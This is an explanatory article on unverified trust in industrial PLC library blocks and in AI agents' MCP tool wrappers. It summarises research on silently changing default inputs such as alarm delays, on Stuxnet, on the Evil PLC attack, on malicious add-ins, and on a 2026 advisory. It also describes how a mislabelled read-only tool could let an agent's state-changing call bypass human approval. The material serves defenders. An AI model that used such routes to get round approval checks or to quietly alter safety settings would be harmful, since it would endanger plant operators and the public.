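# Trusted library functions in industrial controllers and in AI agents' tools: how unverified trust fails

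## What are library blocks and agent tools, and why are they trusted?

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that repeatedly runs a control program to read sensors and drive pumps, valves and motors. PLCs run waterworks, gas pipelines and car assembly lines. Engineers write only part of a PLC's code themselves. Much of the rest comes as library blocks, which are ready-made pieces of control code, usually from the PLC's vendor, that engineers insert into a program and often cannot open.

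Agent tools are a newer kind of ready-made component now reaching the same equipment. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading their results. Each tool is a piece of code, often written by someone else, and the model chooses which to call from their descriptions. People depend on both library blocks and agent tools without looking inside them, usually for decent reasons.

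### What a PLC does in one scan cycle

PLCs belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic arrangement as a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller uses the measurement and a target value (the set point) to calculate a response, and an actuator such as a valve or motor changes the process. Controllers were once panels of relays (electrically operated switches), and changing the logic meant physically changing the panel. The first PLC, the Modicon 084 of 1968, let engineers reprogram the logic instead, according to *SoK*, a survey of PLC security research by López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2024).

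For example, a water tank might have a level sensor and a pump that fills it. The pump should start when the water falls below 2 metres and stop when it rises above 4. The PLC controls the pump in repeated scan cycles, each lasting some milliseconds. In each cycle, it reads the inputs, runs the program and sets the outputs. First, the PLC stores the sensor's signal as a raw number. One piece of code then converts that number to metres, say 1.98, and another compares 1.98 with 2 and marks the pump as "on". After the program has run, the PLC updates its physical outputs and the pump starts.

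Between 2 and 4 metres, the pump should run if the tank is filling and stay off if the tank is draining. The program cannot tell which is happening from the current level alone, so it has to store a small piece of information from one scan to the next.

Real cycles include a little more. Packt's textbook chapter *Understanding the PLC scan cycle* adds diagnostics and communication with other devices. Rockwell Automation's *Execution rules* lists eight steps, including saving the values that the controller must retain and sleeping until the next cycle. Cycle length should stay constant. López-Morales and colleagues explain that if a scan takes too long, a watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault mode.

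Operators monitor and adjust the process through a human-machine interface, usually a screen. The tank's operator can watch the level there and lower the stopping point from 4 metres to 3.5. The screen's software writes the new number into the PLC's memory, and later scans use it. Engineers use an engineering workstation, an ordinary computer, to write the control program, compile it and load it into the PLC. They can therefore change the program's logic, whereas operators normally change only the values it uses. Engineers also decide which values a screen may read or change. For example, in a teaching text from fischertechnik, a maker of training models, each variable has separate settings for whether outside software may read it and whether it may write to it.

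Screens and controllers often come from different manufacturers. OPC UA, a widely used industrial standard, lets them work together. Equipment that supports it offers variables, which other software can read or write, and methods, which other software can call. Possible users of that data range from operator screens to business planning systems and smartphones, according to the OPC Foundation's *Introduction to OPC Unified Architecture*. The standard is open and royalty-free, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued an overview of OPC UA as an international standard, *OPC Unified Architecture*, in December 2025.

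### Why engineers reuse blocks they cannot read

The IEC also publishes IEC 61131-3, which has given PLC vendors a common set of programming languages since 1993. The current edition (IEC, 2025) defines one textual language, structured text, and two graphical ones, ladder diagram (which descends from relay circuits) and function block diagram. In all three, engineers build programs from functions and function blocks.

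A function, such as addition or square root, takes inputs and returns a result, and it has no memory. A function block holds data as well as a procedure, so it can keep track of the past. The tank's pump rule needs a function block because, between 2 and 4 metres, the rule depends on what happened earlier. OPC Foundation's *Introduction to IEC 61131-3* compares a function block to an integrated circuit, with "a well-defined interface and hidden internals", and gives a temperature control loop as its example. Engineers can use the same block many times in one program and in other projects.

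Companies write their own blocks, but vendors supply libraries for the most common jobs. *PCaaD* (Green, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) compares a library function to a tested snippet of code that an engineer pastes in to save time. The programming software copies the snippet into the program at each use and gives each copy of a function block its own memory.

Library blocks are attractive partly because a plant can check that a block works in one area before copying it to the rest. Green and colleagues cite a study of two car assembly plants that found the same libraries used repeatedly across the controllers. Library blocks should also shorten development if engineers can use the same commands on any vendor's controller, which Assembly Magazine reports is a goal of PLCopen, an industry association.

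Uniformity helps the people who build operator screens too. In the brewery that serves as an example in OPC Foundation's *Use cases*, several tanks of the same type each have a copy of one block, so a developer can draw the screen for a tank once and connect it to every copy. According to OPC Foundation's *Interoperability of the new Generation*, such a template can work with any controller that contains the block. (Sameness has a price as well, since published attacks on library blocks depend on it.)

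Engineers normally use a block without seeing its code. *Function Blocks*, a manual page from the motion-control equipment maker Kollmorgen, describes blocks whose users see only the inputs and outputs. Hiding the code this way is ordinary good practice in software, because an engineer who wants to keep a temperature steady should not have to work through the arithmetic first.

Vendors often lock blocks as well. Siemens offers know-how protection, which restricts access to a block with a password. According to a Siemens manual for its S7-1500 controllers, an engineer without the password can still see the block's title, comments, parameters and place in the program structure, among other things. The engineer can also copy the block, call it, and compare the version in the PLC with the version on the workstation, though this comparison can only show whether the two copies match, not what they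 do.

In *To me, to you*, Derbyshire, Maesschalck and colleagues conclude that relying on such blocks takes "a significant amount of trust in the vendor". Engineers can read and edit open-source libraries instead, but the researchers also point out that an organisation securing open code by itself would spend significantly more time than one that imported the vendor's blocks. Choosing the vendor's block is reasonable because the vendor knows the hardware, other plants have run the same code, and a home-made replacement would have no track record.

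Blocks also come with settings. A block for the tank might need the level and the two thresholds, and might also accept a number for how long a high level must last before an alarm sounds. An engineer who has no view on that number leaves it at the value it came with. A block setting left this way is a default input. IEC 61131-3 allows variables to have initial values, and PLCnext's *Variables Properties*, a vendor's manual page, explains that the controller starts with the initial value when it first uses the variable. The number is then stored in the PLC's memory like any other. Because the engineer connected nothing to that input, the surrounding program normally has no instruction that rewrites the number on each scan.

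### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs surrounding software to turn some of that text into actions through tool calls. The software gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model responds with a request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. The software has the tool's code run and returns the result to the model, which then calls another tool or stops. An agent is a system that runs this loop to pursue a goal.

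To keep the tank above 3 metres overnight, the agent would need one tool that reads the level and one that switches the pump. Each tool has a tool wrapper, the code between an agent and a device, which describes an action to the agent, carries it out and reports the result. An agent's tool library is the set of wrappers it can call. The model never handles the PLC's variables directly. When it calls the tool to stop the pump, the wrapper has to find the right variable on the right controller, write the right value to it and compose a reply.

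Many wrappers now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a server offers tools to an agent. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. The agent's side of the connection, called the client, requests a list of tools from the server and receives each tool's name, a definition of its inputs and usually a plain-language description. The MCP specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them based on its own interpretation of the situation.

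The same specification recommends that application developers always let a person refuse a call. The protocol cannot enforce its security principles itself, according to another part of the Model Context Protocol documentation. The documentation also classes tools as "arbitrary code execution", which means code that could do anything its host computer permits.

MCP has spread quickly. In July 2026, its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main development kits (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports fourfold growth within the year. These figures include downloads by all kinds of software developers, so they don't show how many plants use the protocol.

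The version that came out that month also dropped continuing sessions between client and server, so each request now stands alone. A server that needs to remember something between calls gives the model a label, which the model has to pass back on the next call. The link between calls therefore depends on the model, whereas a function block keeps its own memory from scan to scan.

In a factory, the wrapper mostly translates between the AI application and the machine. Control Design's trade-press article *What is model context protocol?* gives the example of "Stop motor 3", an instruction that the wrapper converts into addresses on a particular controller and sends on by OPC UA or another industrial protocol. The article estimates that this adds 10 to 100 milliseconds, while the machine's control loop has to stay under 10. An agent is therefore too slow to replace the scan cycle. Its role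 is roughly that of an operator's screen, reading and changing values while the PLC keeps running its program. Engineers can program the PLC to check a value from an agent before acting on it. Companies already sell such connections.

### Three kinds of trust

Anyone who uses a library block or tool wrapper without inspecting it trusts that it behaves as described, that its settings stay as they were left, and that its reports are true. These assumptions are worth distinguishing because evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

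Trust in behaviour is the most familiar kind. A block's description is the vendor's documentation, and the engineer has some grounds for believing it from the vendor's testing, the block's history in other plants, and trials with real water before the tank goes into service. A tool's description is text from whoever wrote the server, and the model gets that text instead of the code. MCP also lets a server attach annotations, which are labels for how a tool behaves, such as that it only reads and changes nothing. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so the question becomes how anyone comes to trust a server. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes a client that might automatically approve a tool with a read-only label from a trusted server. If the label were wrong, a call that changes something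 would go ahead without anyone's approval.

Trusting settings means relying on them to stay as they were when tested. Suppose the engineer tested the tank's alarm with the delay at zero. Three years later, the plant still depends on that delay being zero. Tests of the block's code can't ensure this, because even flawless code gives a different result with a different delay. A wrapper also has settings, such as the highest pump speed it will accept or the address of the controller it writes to. The tool library itself can change too. MCP allows a server's list of tools to vary over time, so a person who reviewed the tools on Monday has approved only the list as it was that day. MCP recommends that servers with the relevant feature notify clients that have asked for such notices.

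The last kind is trust in reports, which is easy to overlook when everything works. The tank's block may have an output labelled "pump running". That signal might come from a contact on the motor, or it might only repeat the command that the PLC sent. The two look alike on the operator's screen. Tool results have the same ambiguity. "Pump stopped" could mean that the PLC accepted an instruction, that the pump's variable now reads "off", or that the water has stopped flowing. MCP's specification recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, and a server can define the expected format for this check. A format check catches a missing number or a word where a number belongs, but it accepts a reported level of 3.1 metres even if the tank's real level is different.

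## How have researchers shown that vendor library blocks can be abused?

Researchers at Lancaster University in the UK and their collaborators have published most of the work on this question. Between 2021 and 2023, they showed that someone who can already reach a PLC over the network can work out which library blocks it runs and change numbers that those blocks depend on. In these experiments, the blocks still ran as designed, using whatever numbers were in their memory.

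### How identical blocks give a plant away

An attacker who gets into a plant's network still knows little about the plant. A PLC's memory looks like a long list of unlabelled numbers, where one might be a water level and the next a pump's running time. Changing them at random could well stop the process, but to cause a particular kind of harm, the attacker must know what each number represents. Green and colleagues call this knowledge process comprehension. They report that academics and practitioners broadly agreed that an attacker couldn't quietly get enough of it from the PLC alone and would have to combine several sources.

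Their 2021 paper argues that library blocks undermine that view. In the controllers they studied, a vendor's function block has the same memory layout in a waterworks, a power station or a laboratory, and other equipment can read that memory over the network, much as an operator's screen does. Someone can therefore study a block in advance, recognise it in a plant they have never seen, and know what each number in its memory means.

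Green and colleagues demonstrated this on the Siemens S7-300, a widely used PLC series that dates from the mid-1990s. The data they could read included the settings of a communication link. They could also read the username and password of a mail account from a block that sends alert emails, because the PLC stored them as plain text.

An attacker who recognises a counter block knows that the PLC is counting something, but not whether it is counting products on an assembly line or litres of treated water. Simple functions have no memory of their own, so they leave nothing to recognise. Blocks that a plant's engineers wrote themselves don't appear in any public library, although a company that uses the same home-made block everywhere creates a similar risk on a smaller scale. Green and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not give full process comprehension, and they left the problem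 of tying a block to a particular pump or valve for later work.

### Why default inputs are the weak point

When someone changes a number in the block's memory, how long the change lasts depends on how the original number got there.

For the delay input on the tank's alarm, the engineer can connect a variable from elsewhere in the program, type a number directly, or leave the default. In the first two cases, the program copies the value into the block's memory on every scan. An attacker's change to that copy disappears within milliseconds, so the attacker would have to keep overwriting it. But the PLC writes a default value only when it initialises, so a single change stays in place.

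If someone changes the alarm's delay from zero, it returns to zero only if the programmer typed in the zero instead of relying on the default. This is easy to miss because the alarm behaves the same either way in normal operation and passes the same tests, so typing in a zero that is already the default looks pointless.

Connecting a variable to a block's input gives somewhat weaker protection than typing in a number. The program copies whatever the variable holds, so if someone can change the variable and nothing else in the program rewrites it, the altered value reaches the block on the next scan.

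Supplying inputs explicitly does not protect the working values that a block also keeps in memory, such as a counter's running total. The surrounding program can't supply that total on each scan without defeating the purpose of the counter. Green and colleagues found that they could reset such a total even when the engineer had supplied the reset input explicitly. They trace this to how the vendor wrote the block, so only the vendor can fix it.

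### What a scan of ten vendor blocks found

Maesschalck, Staves and colleagues (2022), in *Walking Under the Ladder Logic*, measured how much of a block's memory can be changed. They built a scanner, PLC-VBS, for people who assess risks at a plant. It tries to change each byte (eight binary digits) of a block's memory and checks whether the PLC accepted the change. Five seconds later, it checks whether the program has put the old value back, and then it restores the original.

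The researchers ran the scanner on ten Siemens library blocks on an S7-300. The blocks ranged from simple counters to ones that send email or exchange data with other controllers. Testing a company's own control code would have been more realistic, but the researchers thought companies were unlikely to let anyone discuss that code's weaknesses in public.

With default inputs, the scanner could change memory in all ten blocks, for a total of 3,213 of 3,327 bytes. Typing in numbers wherever the blocks allowed them reduced the total to 2,994 bytes, and connecting variables instead gave a similar total. Nearly all the changes were still there after five seconds.

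A fall from 97% to 90% makes explicit inputs look barely worth the trouble. However, three large blocks account for 94% of the bytes, and they hide what happened in the other seven:

| Blocks | Total bytes | Changeable with default inputs | Changeable with typed-in inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest | 3,132 | 3,055 (98%) | 2,905 (93%) |
| Seven smaller | 195 | 158 (81%) | 89 (46%) |
| All ten | 3,327 | 3,213 (97%) | 2,994 (90%) |

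When every input was set explicitly, the scanner could change nothing in one small block, which produces a timed pulse. Explicit inputs made little difference to the large blocks, which handle email and communication between devices, presumably because most of their memory holds something other than inputs that the program rewrites.

Bytes are also a crude unit of measurement, because the scanner can't tell a byte that holds part of an alarm threshold from one that holds nothing that matters. A person has to match each byte to a variable and work out what the plant would do if it changed. Maesschalck and colleagues did this for the block that counts upwards. Setting its inputs explicitly protected the limit at which the counter gives its signal, but the running total could still be changed in all three configurations. The scanner could not change the signal itself, but the signal depends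 on the total.

They then give an example of a program in which the counter records how often a valve opens, and another block emails an engineer when the count reaches ten. If someone interfered with the count, the email would never go out, even though the email block was intact. The researchers did not stage this scenario in a working plant. They also thought it unlikely that an engineer would leave the counter's limit at its default of zero, since the block would be of little use that way. The settings most at risk are probably those whose defaults already suit the plant, because nobody has a reason to change them.

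A plant's usual security tools would not have found any of this. The researchers ran two well-known vulnerability scanners on the same PLC, and both reported only generic weaknesses. One of them also crashed the PLC.

### Open-source blocks and an alarm that stays quiet

Derbyshire and colleagues, a team that overlaps heavily with the previous one, ran the same scanner on two open-source blocks from the Siemens Open Library, a free collection for Siemens PLCs. One block handles a sensor reading, and the other is an interlock, which typically stops equipment from running unless certain conditions hold.

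Of the 117 bytes in the two blocks, the scanner could change 52 (44%) at once, and 48 (41%) were still changed after five seconds. These percentages are well below the figures for the vendor's blocks, but the comparison is loose because two blocks are very few and they do different jobs from the ten that Siemens supplied. The test does show that publishing a block's code doesn't remove the weakness. This is as expected, since a default input works the same way whether or not anyone can read the code around it.

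While setting up the test, the researchers noticed an input of the sensor block that sets how long a very low reading must last before the block raises an alarm, much like the delay on the tank's high-level alarm. Such delays are useful because sloshing water can make the reading cross the threshold again and again, and operators who get an alarm each time may stop paying attention. The block's delay is set to zero by default, which turns it off, and the documentation recommends leaving it there.

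The advice to leave the delay at its default of zero is sensible for an alarm, which then sounds as soon as the level is too low. But following it leaves a safety-relevant setting on a default input, and nothing in the program restores the zero if it changes. The scan confirmed that someone with network access could change the number and that the change would last. With an extremely long delay, the alarm would stay quiet while the level kept falling.

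The documentation recommends the weak configuration, so an engineer who reads the manual closely is as exposed as one who never opens it, and a reviewer who compares the program with the manual will find no mistake. Derbyshire and colleagues saw the same kind of advice in the documentation for many other library blocks that they did not scan, including one for PID control, a standard method of holding a quantity such as temperature near its set point.

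Openness does make repair easier, because anyone can edit these blocks or rewrite the advice in the manual, while users of a locked block have to wait for the vendor. The researchers describe their test as a proof of concept and say they did not intend it as criticism of the library.

### Why network access comes first

In all these experiments, the attacker can already send requests to the PLC. Green and colleagues write that an attacker could gain this access through, for example, a PLC connected directly to the public internet, an insecure wireless network, an infected USB stick, or a trusted computer taken over after a malicious email. In a well-run plant, each of these means that some other protection has already failed.

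This condition makes the findings less alarming than a figure like 97% seems on its own. An attacker with that much access could disrupt a plant without knowing anything about library blocks. The blocks make it easier to target one alarm rather than change everything at once, and default inputs make the attack easier to hide because it takes only one change.

Network filters gave only partial protection when Green and colleagues tested four commercial products on a model of a remote site. Three of the four blocked attempts to read and change block memory when the requests came from an unknown computer, but none did when they came from a computer the site trusted. Operator screens send the same kinds of request all day, so a filter that refused them would also leave operators unable to see or control the process. A fifth product, which only monitored traffic, recorded every attempt but classed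 most of those from trusted computers as routine events. The team notes that security staff typically act only on alarms.

Writable memory, blocks that retain values and ready-made defaults are each reasonable design choices, but together they allow a number that the plant relies on to sit in writable memory for years with nothing checking or renewing it. This weakness doesn't depend on a programming error, so there is no faulty line of code that a vendor could correct in an update.

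### What Siemens replied

Green and colleagues reported their findings to Siemens, Rockwell and ABB, and their paper includes Siemens's reply. The company called the memory addressing in the S7-300 and a related product "a design decision from the 90s" and said it could not easily change this without breaking existing installations. It advised customers to restrict network access and use several layers of defence. It also pointed to its newer S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers, which have additional protection and what Siemens calls optimised data blocks.

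The difference is in how other equipment finds a value. In the S7-300, each value has a fixed, numbered position, and an operator screen reads whatever is stored there. If Siemens rearranged the memory, screens in existing plants would read the wrong values. In an optimised data block, equipment looks up a value by name, so the value's position no longer has to be predictable.

Siemens was right that it could not simply rearrange the old controllers, but they will be around for a long time. Derbyshire (2025) notes in *Industrial Ouroboros* that the company will support the S7-300 until 2033.

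Green and colleagues welcomed the newer features as a positive step but noted gaps. At the time, optimisation was not available for every library block, and they considered their techniques applicable to blocks without it. To work with optimised blocks, screens from other manufacturers had to support a newer Siemens protocol. If they didn't, a programmer might turn optimisation off altogether to get the system working, which would bring back the fixed positions. The newer controllers could also refuse network requests to some areas of memory, but that option was off by default and did not yet cover function block memory.

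The researchers also said they believed attackers could circumvent the newer protections. For example, standard variable names might reveal a block much as fixed positions do. They did not demonstrate this and left it to future work, so their practical objections are better supported than their prediction. Both describe the products as they were in 2021, and neither of the later scanning studies included one of the newer controllers.

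### How far the results extend

The two scanning studies together cover twelve blocks, all on the S7-300. The researchers picked the ten vendor blocks to represent a range of functions, so the percentages don't estimate how much of the whole Siemens library is open to change. None of the three studies surveyed working plants to see how often engineers leave important inputs at their defaults. That would be more useful to a plant's owner than the share of changeable bytes, because one alarm delay matters more than a hundred changeable bytes in an unimportant block.

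There is less evidence on other manufacturers. In initial experiments, Green and colleagues found that a Rockwell controller stored block data in a similar, standardised way that other equipment could read and change over the network. They also found the same weaknesses in blocks that ABB supplies so that Siemens PLCs can control ABB's motor drives. They suggest that other vendors' devices are equally exploitable, but initial findings from two companies are limited support for such a broad claim. Maesschalck and colleagues expected their approach to work on other makes of PLC but did not test it on any.

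In the latest study in this line, Derbyshire (2025) again used the S7-300, this time to examine vendor blocks that pass data from one PLC to another. An attacker who can reach the first controller could misuse these blocks to read or change data in a second one that the attacker can't contact directly. The technique relies on the controllers' normal functions and works only where the plant has already set up such a link. This matters because some plants treat a controller as safe if it can be reached only through another controller. The study extends the earlier findings to a new use, but Derbyshire was on the original team, so it is not an independent replication.

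*Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2022) independently supports the broader claim that PLCs are vulnerable by design. It reports a three-year study that included measurements on 23 PLCs, and it attributes the threats it demonstrates to the way PLCs run control programs without supervision, rather than to the ordinary software flaws that most earlier research looked for. That is a much larger sample of controllers, but the study did not test default inputs in library blocks. No outside team appears to have repeated the Lancaster scans.

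Other groups have examined library code closely, but they were looking for programming errors. Their main method is fuzzing, in which a tool runs code with huge numbers of varied inputs until something goes wrong. In *ICSQuartz* (2025), Villa, Doumanidis and colleagues fuzzed widely distributed PLC libraries, and their reports led to several bug fixes. They also explain that outsiders struggle to fuzz vendor libraries because these usually come compiled, with only enough readable code to show how to call them.

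In *An LLM-Driven Fuzzing Framework for Detecting Logic Instruction Bugs in PLCs*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested vendor libraries on real controllers, using a language model to write the test programs. On six PLCs from three vendors, they found 19 bugs in the built-in instructions, four of them previously unknown. Several could force a PLC to shut down. In one case, a command to stop a movement interfered with an earlier command that had not finished, and the controller crashed before the machine reached its target position. Vendors often reuse the same library across product lines, so one bug can appear in several models.

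Errors like these fit the usual security process, in which someone reports a flaw, an agency publishes a warning and the supplier issues a corrected version. In 2024, for example, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory about a flaw in OSCAT Basic, a shared library of PLC code. The flaw let someone with local access read a limited amount of the PLC's internal data and possibly crash a service. The advisory could list the affected versions, so a plant could check whether it had one. Default inputs have no faulty version to list, so a plant can find out whether it is exposed only by checking its own programs for settings its engineers left unchanged.

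## How else has trust in industrial software been abused, and do real attackers need it?

The Lancaster researchers changed numbers that unmodified vendor code relied on. Attackers and other researchers have abused trust in other parts of industrial systems, including the software that shows engineers what a PLC contains, the data a PLC sends back, the extensions engineers install, and the components PLC vendors buy from other companies.

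### Stuxnet and the replaced library

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing the code in Siemens PLCs. It also hid the change from the plant's engineers. Their programming software communicated with the PLC through a Siemens library file (an ordinary software library, not a library block), which Stuxnet replaced with its own version on the engineering workstation. When an engineer asked to see the PLC's program, the replacement left out the code Stuxnet had added.

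Reading the code carefully did not help. Comparing the PLC's program with the workstation's copy would not have helped either, because the PLC's program was read through the replaced file. The engineers needed an independent check, a test of a result that does not rely on the component that produced it. For example, a clean workstation with the original Siemens file would have shown the added code.

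Microsoft patched the Windows flaws that Stuxnet used to spread, and Siemens gave its customers a tool for finding and removing the malware. These measures dealt with Stuxnet itself, but engineers still normally view a PLC's program through the vendor's software on an ordinary computer. If someone has tampered with that software, engineers have little reason to trust what it displays.

### Engineering software that believed the controller

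In Stuxnet, a compromised workstation misled engineers about the PLC. In 2022, researchers at Claroty, which sells protection for industrial networks, showed that a compromised PLC could also be used against the workstation. They called this the "Evil PLC" attack.

Engineers troubleshooting a PLC often use software on their workstation to read back its program and settings. Claroty found that an attacker who already controlled the PLC could leave data in it that made the workstation run the attacker's code during this step. Claroty demonstrated the attack on products from seven companies: Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric, GE, B&R, XINJE, OVARRO and Emerson.

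An attacker would gain a lot by moving from the PLC to the workstation. A PLC may control one pump, while the workstation can often reach every PLC on the network and change its program. The workstation also holds the project files, with their names and comments, which Claroty calls the best source of information about the process. With these files, an attacker has much less need to work out what a PLC's unlabelled numbers mean. Contractors add to the risk because they connect the same laptop to PLCs at many companies, so an attacker could use a poorly protected remote site to reach better protected ones.

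All the flaws were in the workstation software, not in the PLCs' firmware (their built-in software). In most cases, the workstation software accepted whatever the PLC sent without thorough security checks. The data in a PLC normally comes from the same engineering software, so a developer might not consider that a stranger could have written it.

Most of the seven companies issued fixes or other protective measures. Unlike a default input, each flaw was a programming error that the vendor could correct. Claroty acknowledges that it is hard to get every plant to install the updates, especially in critical infrastructure, so it also recommends that plants restrict access to their PLCs and have PLCs accept connections only from workstations that prove their identity with a digital certificate. Many industrial products did not yet fully support that arrangement.

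Claroty also suggests that defenders could use the weakness against intruders. Attackers often use the same commercial engineering software as everyone else, so a decoy PLC could compromise the computer of anyone who tried to copy its program.

### Robot programs and add-ins with too much power

Engineers also trust code that they install to extend a machine or workstation. Federico Maggi of the security company Trend Micro and Marcello Pogliani of the Politecnico di Milano examined this trust in two reports.

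Maggi and Pogliani's *Rogue Automation* began when they came across an online store that offered apps for heavy industrial machines. One app, for an industrial robot, had a flaw that would let an outsider copy any file from the robot's controller. The vendor promptly acknowledged the problem and removed the app from the store. By then, a few hundred users had downloaded it, and it could still be running in some of their factories. Automation engineers also continued to share it on an online forum.

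The researchers were more concerned about what any such program was allowed to do. A phone app has to ask for permission before it uses the microphone or the network. On the robot they studied, they found no restricted instructions in the manual or in their own tests, so the robot would run whatever program it was given. A program meant only to move an arm could also handle files and load more code. A year later, they knew of three more robot programming languages with equally powerful features.

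A factory that installs such a program relies on its programmer's good intentions and competence, with no permission system to limit the damage if either is lacking. Maggi and Pogliani don't blame the programmers much. The languages are decades old, and their designers don't seem to have considered an active attacker. A factory's machines, programs and staff are all tied to one manufacturer's language, so switching is expensive and the researchers consider fixing the design impractical.

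They offered a partial substitute, a prototype tool that scans robot programs for vulnerable or malicious patterns before anyone runs them. They tested it on 100 program files. Most of the 100 open-source programs they examined had flaws that could let an attacker control or disrupt a robot's movements, although the most serious flaws were in demonstration code. That sample can't show how common such flaws are in working factories, which mostly keep their code private. The flaws are still worrying because programmers copy published examples. In an earlier project, the researchers found vulnerable code in an industrial router that exactly matched an online tutorial for beginners.

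The other report, Maggi and Pogliani's *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems*, covers a whole production line, a teaching and research installation in Milan that cost about €250,000 and made toy mobile phones. Each of its seven stations had Siemens PLCs. One attack they tried was a malicious add-in, an extension for industrial software. Some vendors distribute add-ins through services much like a phone's app store, and developers now share tools for AI agents in similar ways.

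As with the robot programs, nothing confined the add-in to its intended job. It had full capabilities on the system where it ran, and an attacker could use it to quietly alter the programs that machines would later run. Engineers who install an add-in from a vendor's store may reasonably assume that someone has vetted it, but Maggi and Pogliani warn that a store that is not properly secured gives an attacker an indirect route to the engineering workstation and from there to the production floor.

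They reported individual flaws through Trend Micro's disclosure programme, but they stress that their subject was the design of such systems, which fixing one product doesn't change. They acknowledge that they studied a single installation and deliberately assumed an advanced attacker, and they considered it relatively unlikely at the time that attackers would get into such systems remotely. They didn't test whether people would fall for the tricks some attacks might involve.

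The same report describes a change in whom a factory has to trust. Some factories now use small programmable devices that run custom code in place of traditional PLCs. The user of a traditional PLC mostly relies on one vendor, while the user of a custom device becomes responsible for software that may include many libraries from different authors, who may themselves have used other people's libraries.

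### Components inside the controller

Traditional PLCs contain other companies' code as well. A manufacturer may buy the software component that lets its PLC communicate over a network instead of writing it, much as an engineer uses a library block. The plant that buys the PLC may never learn that the component is there.

Krotofil (2021), in *Attack surface of supply chain*, a conference talk in Bern, points to three collections of flaws of this sort, Urgent/11, Ripple20 and Amnesia:33, which researchers published between July 2019 and December 2020. Each concerned networking code that many manufacturers had built into their products, so one programming error could appear in devices from otherwise unrelated makers. Most of the talk is about vendor library blocks and covers much the same ground as the Lancaster studies. The networking flaws and the library-block problem are related because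 in both cases standard code gives an attacker the same opening in many places.

In earlier research, for example, the security company Forescout found a flaw in the network software Nucleus. Several products contain the affected component, including some PLCs from WAGO. Someone comparing two of these PLCs for a waterworks could read both data sheets without learning that they share the flaw.

Manufacturers can have devices certified against IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial security. The certificate is meant to assure buyers that a product resists network attacks and has no known vulnerabilities, but Krotofil argues that certification is mostly functional testing and finds only the easy problems. A functional test can confirm that a PLC requires a password without showing whether the password can be bypassed. She says that even researchers who are "not very advanced"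 regularly break the login schemes of industrial PLCs. This is her expert judgement, and her slides give no figures on how many certified products have failed in this way.

She also objects that owners get the blame whenever someone exploits their equipment, and argues that vendors should share that blame. Her case is particularly strong for hidden components, because an owner can reasonably be expected to change a default password but can't look for flaws in a component they don't know they have.

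The supplier of a shared component can usually fix an error, but each manufacturer then has to build the fix into its own product. Plants remain exposed until they install the update, which may have to wait months for a planned shutdown. With a list of the components in each product, known as a software bill of materials, owners could at least tell when a newly published flaw affected them.

### Exposed controllers and the August 2026 advisory

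Stuxnet was a real attack, while the Evil PLC, robot and add-in attacks were researchers' demonstrations. Recent activity against PLCs suggests that many attackers can manage with much simpler methods.

In August 2026, five US agencies issued a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). They reported that attackers were using internet scanning services to find PLCs in the United States that were reachable from the internet and ran outdated software or were otherwise poorly protected. Some still had default login settings or barely any login protection. For the rest, the attackers could use publicly known vulnerabilities.

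The attackers used AI to write their scripts, which they built on freely available software for communicating with Siemens PLCs. The agencies say this greatly reduces the expertise and time that such an attack requires. The scripts could read and change a PLC's memory, its configuration and its control program. Someone with that much access to the water tank's PLC could rewrite the rule that stops the pump at 4 metres, so they wouldn't have to find an alarm delay that an engineer left at its default.

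The attackers in the campaign abused trust to some extent by disguising their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools, but this only helped them avoid notice. They got in because the PLCs were exposed and poorly protected.

The advisory says the attackers had read and written data in PLCs, but it doesn't describe any damage. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and refining their methods for later disruption. They don't say how many PLCs the attackers reached. Their list of targeted models runs from old ones such as the S7-300 to the newer S7-1200 and S7-1500, including versions used for safety functions. A plant that replaces an old PLC can therefore still be a target, although the targeting of newer models doesn't prove that their protections failed.

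The agencies point out that outside contractors and service companies may have remote access to a plant's PLCs without the owner realising that this puts the equipment at risk. Such a plant does rely on unverified trust, but the trust is in how a contractor set up a connection, which an ordinary network check could reveal.

Other incidents follow the same pattern. Claroty says attackers used accessible PLCs in a 2020 attack on Israel's water supply and tried to flood the water with chlorine. It notes that PLCs on the internet generally have no way to check who is connecting or what that person may do. According to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions in the summer of 2026 that allegedly involved Iranian attackers targeting PLCs. The August advisory does not name a culprit. Forescout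 says recent attacks on exposed PLCs at US water facilities disrupted operations, and it takes them as evidence that attackers don't need sophisticated methods when the equipment is open to them.

For a plant with a PLC on the public internet, disconnecting it and setting a proper password will do more good than reviewing every default input, because an attacker who can replace the whole program can undo any fixes from the review.

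### What trusted software still offers an attacker

This evidence is biased toward crude attacks on exposed equipment, which are easier to discover than subtle ones. It also provides little information about plants that have already dealt with the obvious weaknesses.

Natanz was not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet's makers had to get their malware in by other means, such as infected USB sticks. In Havex, a spying campaign that began around 2013, attackers hid malware in software installers on industrial suppliers' own websites, and customers who downloaded the installers brought it into their networks. Trust in a supplier is most useful to attackers when they can't reach a target directly, so it may matter more as plants get better at keeping their PLCs off the internet.

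Trusted software also helps an attacker stay hidden. An engineer who compares the tank's program with a stored copy should notice a rewritten pump rule, but may have no reason to check the current value of an alarm delay. Staying hidden could be essential to an attacker who wants equipment to wear out or a product to be slightly wrong for months, though it matters little to one who wants to publicly shut down a waterworks for a day.

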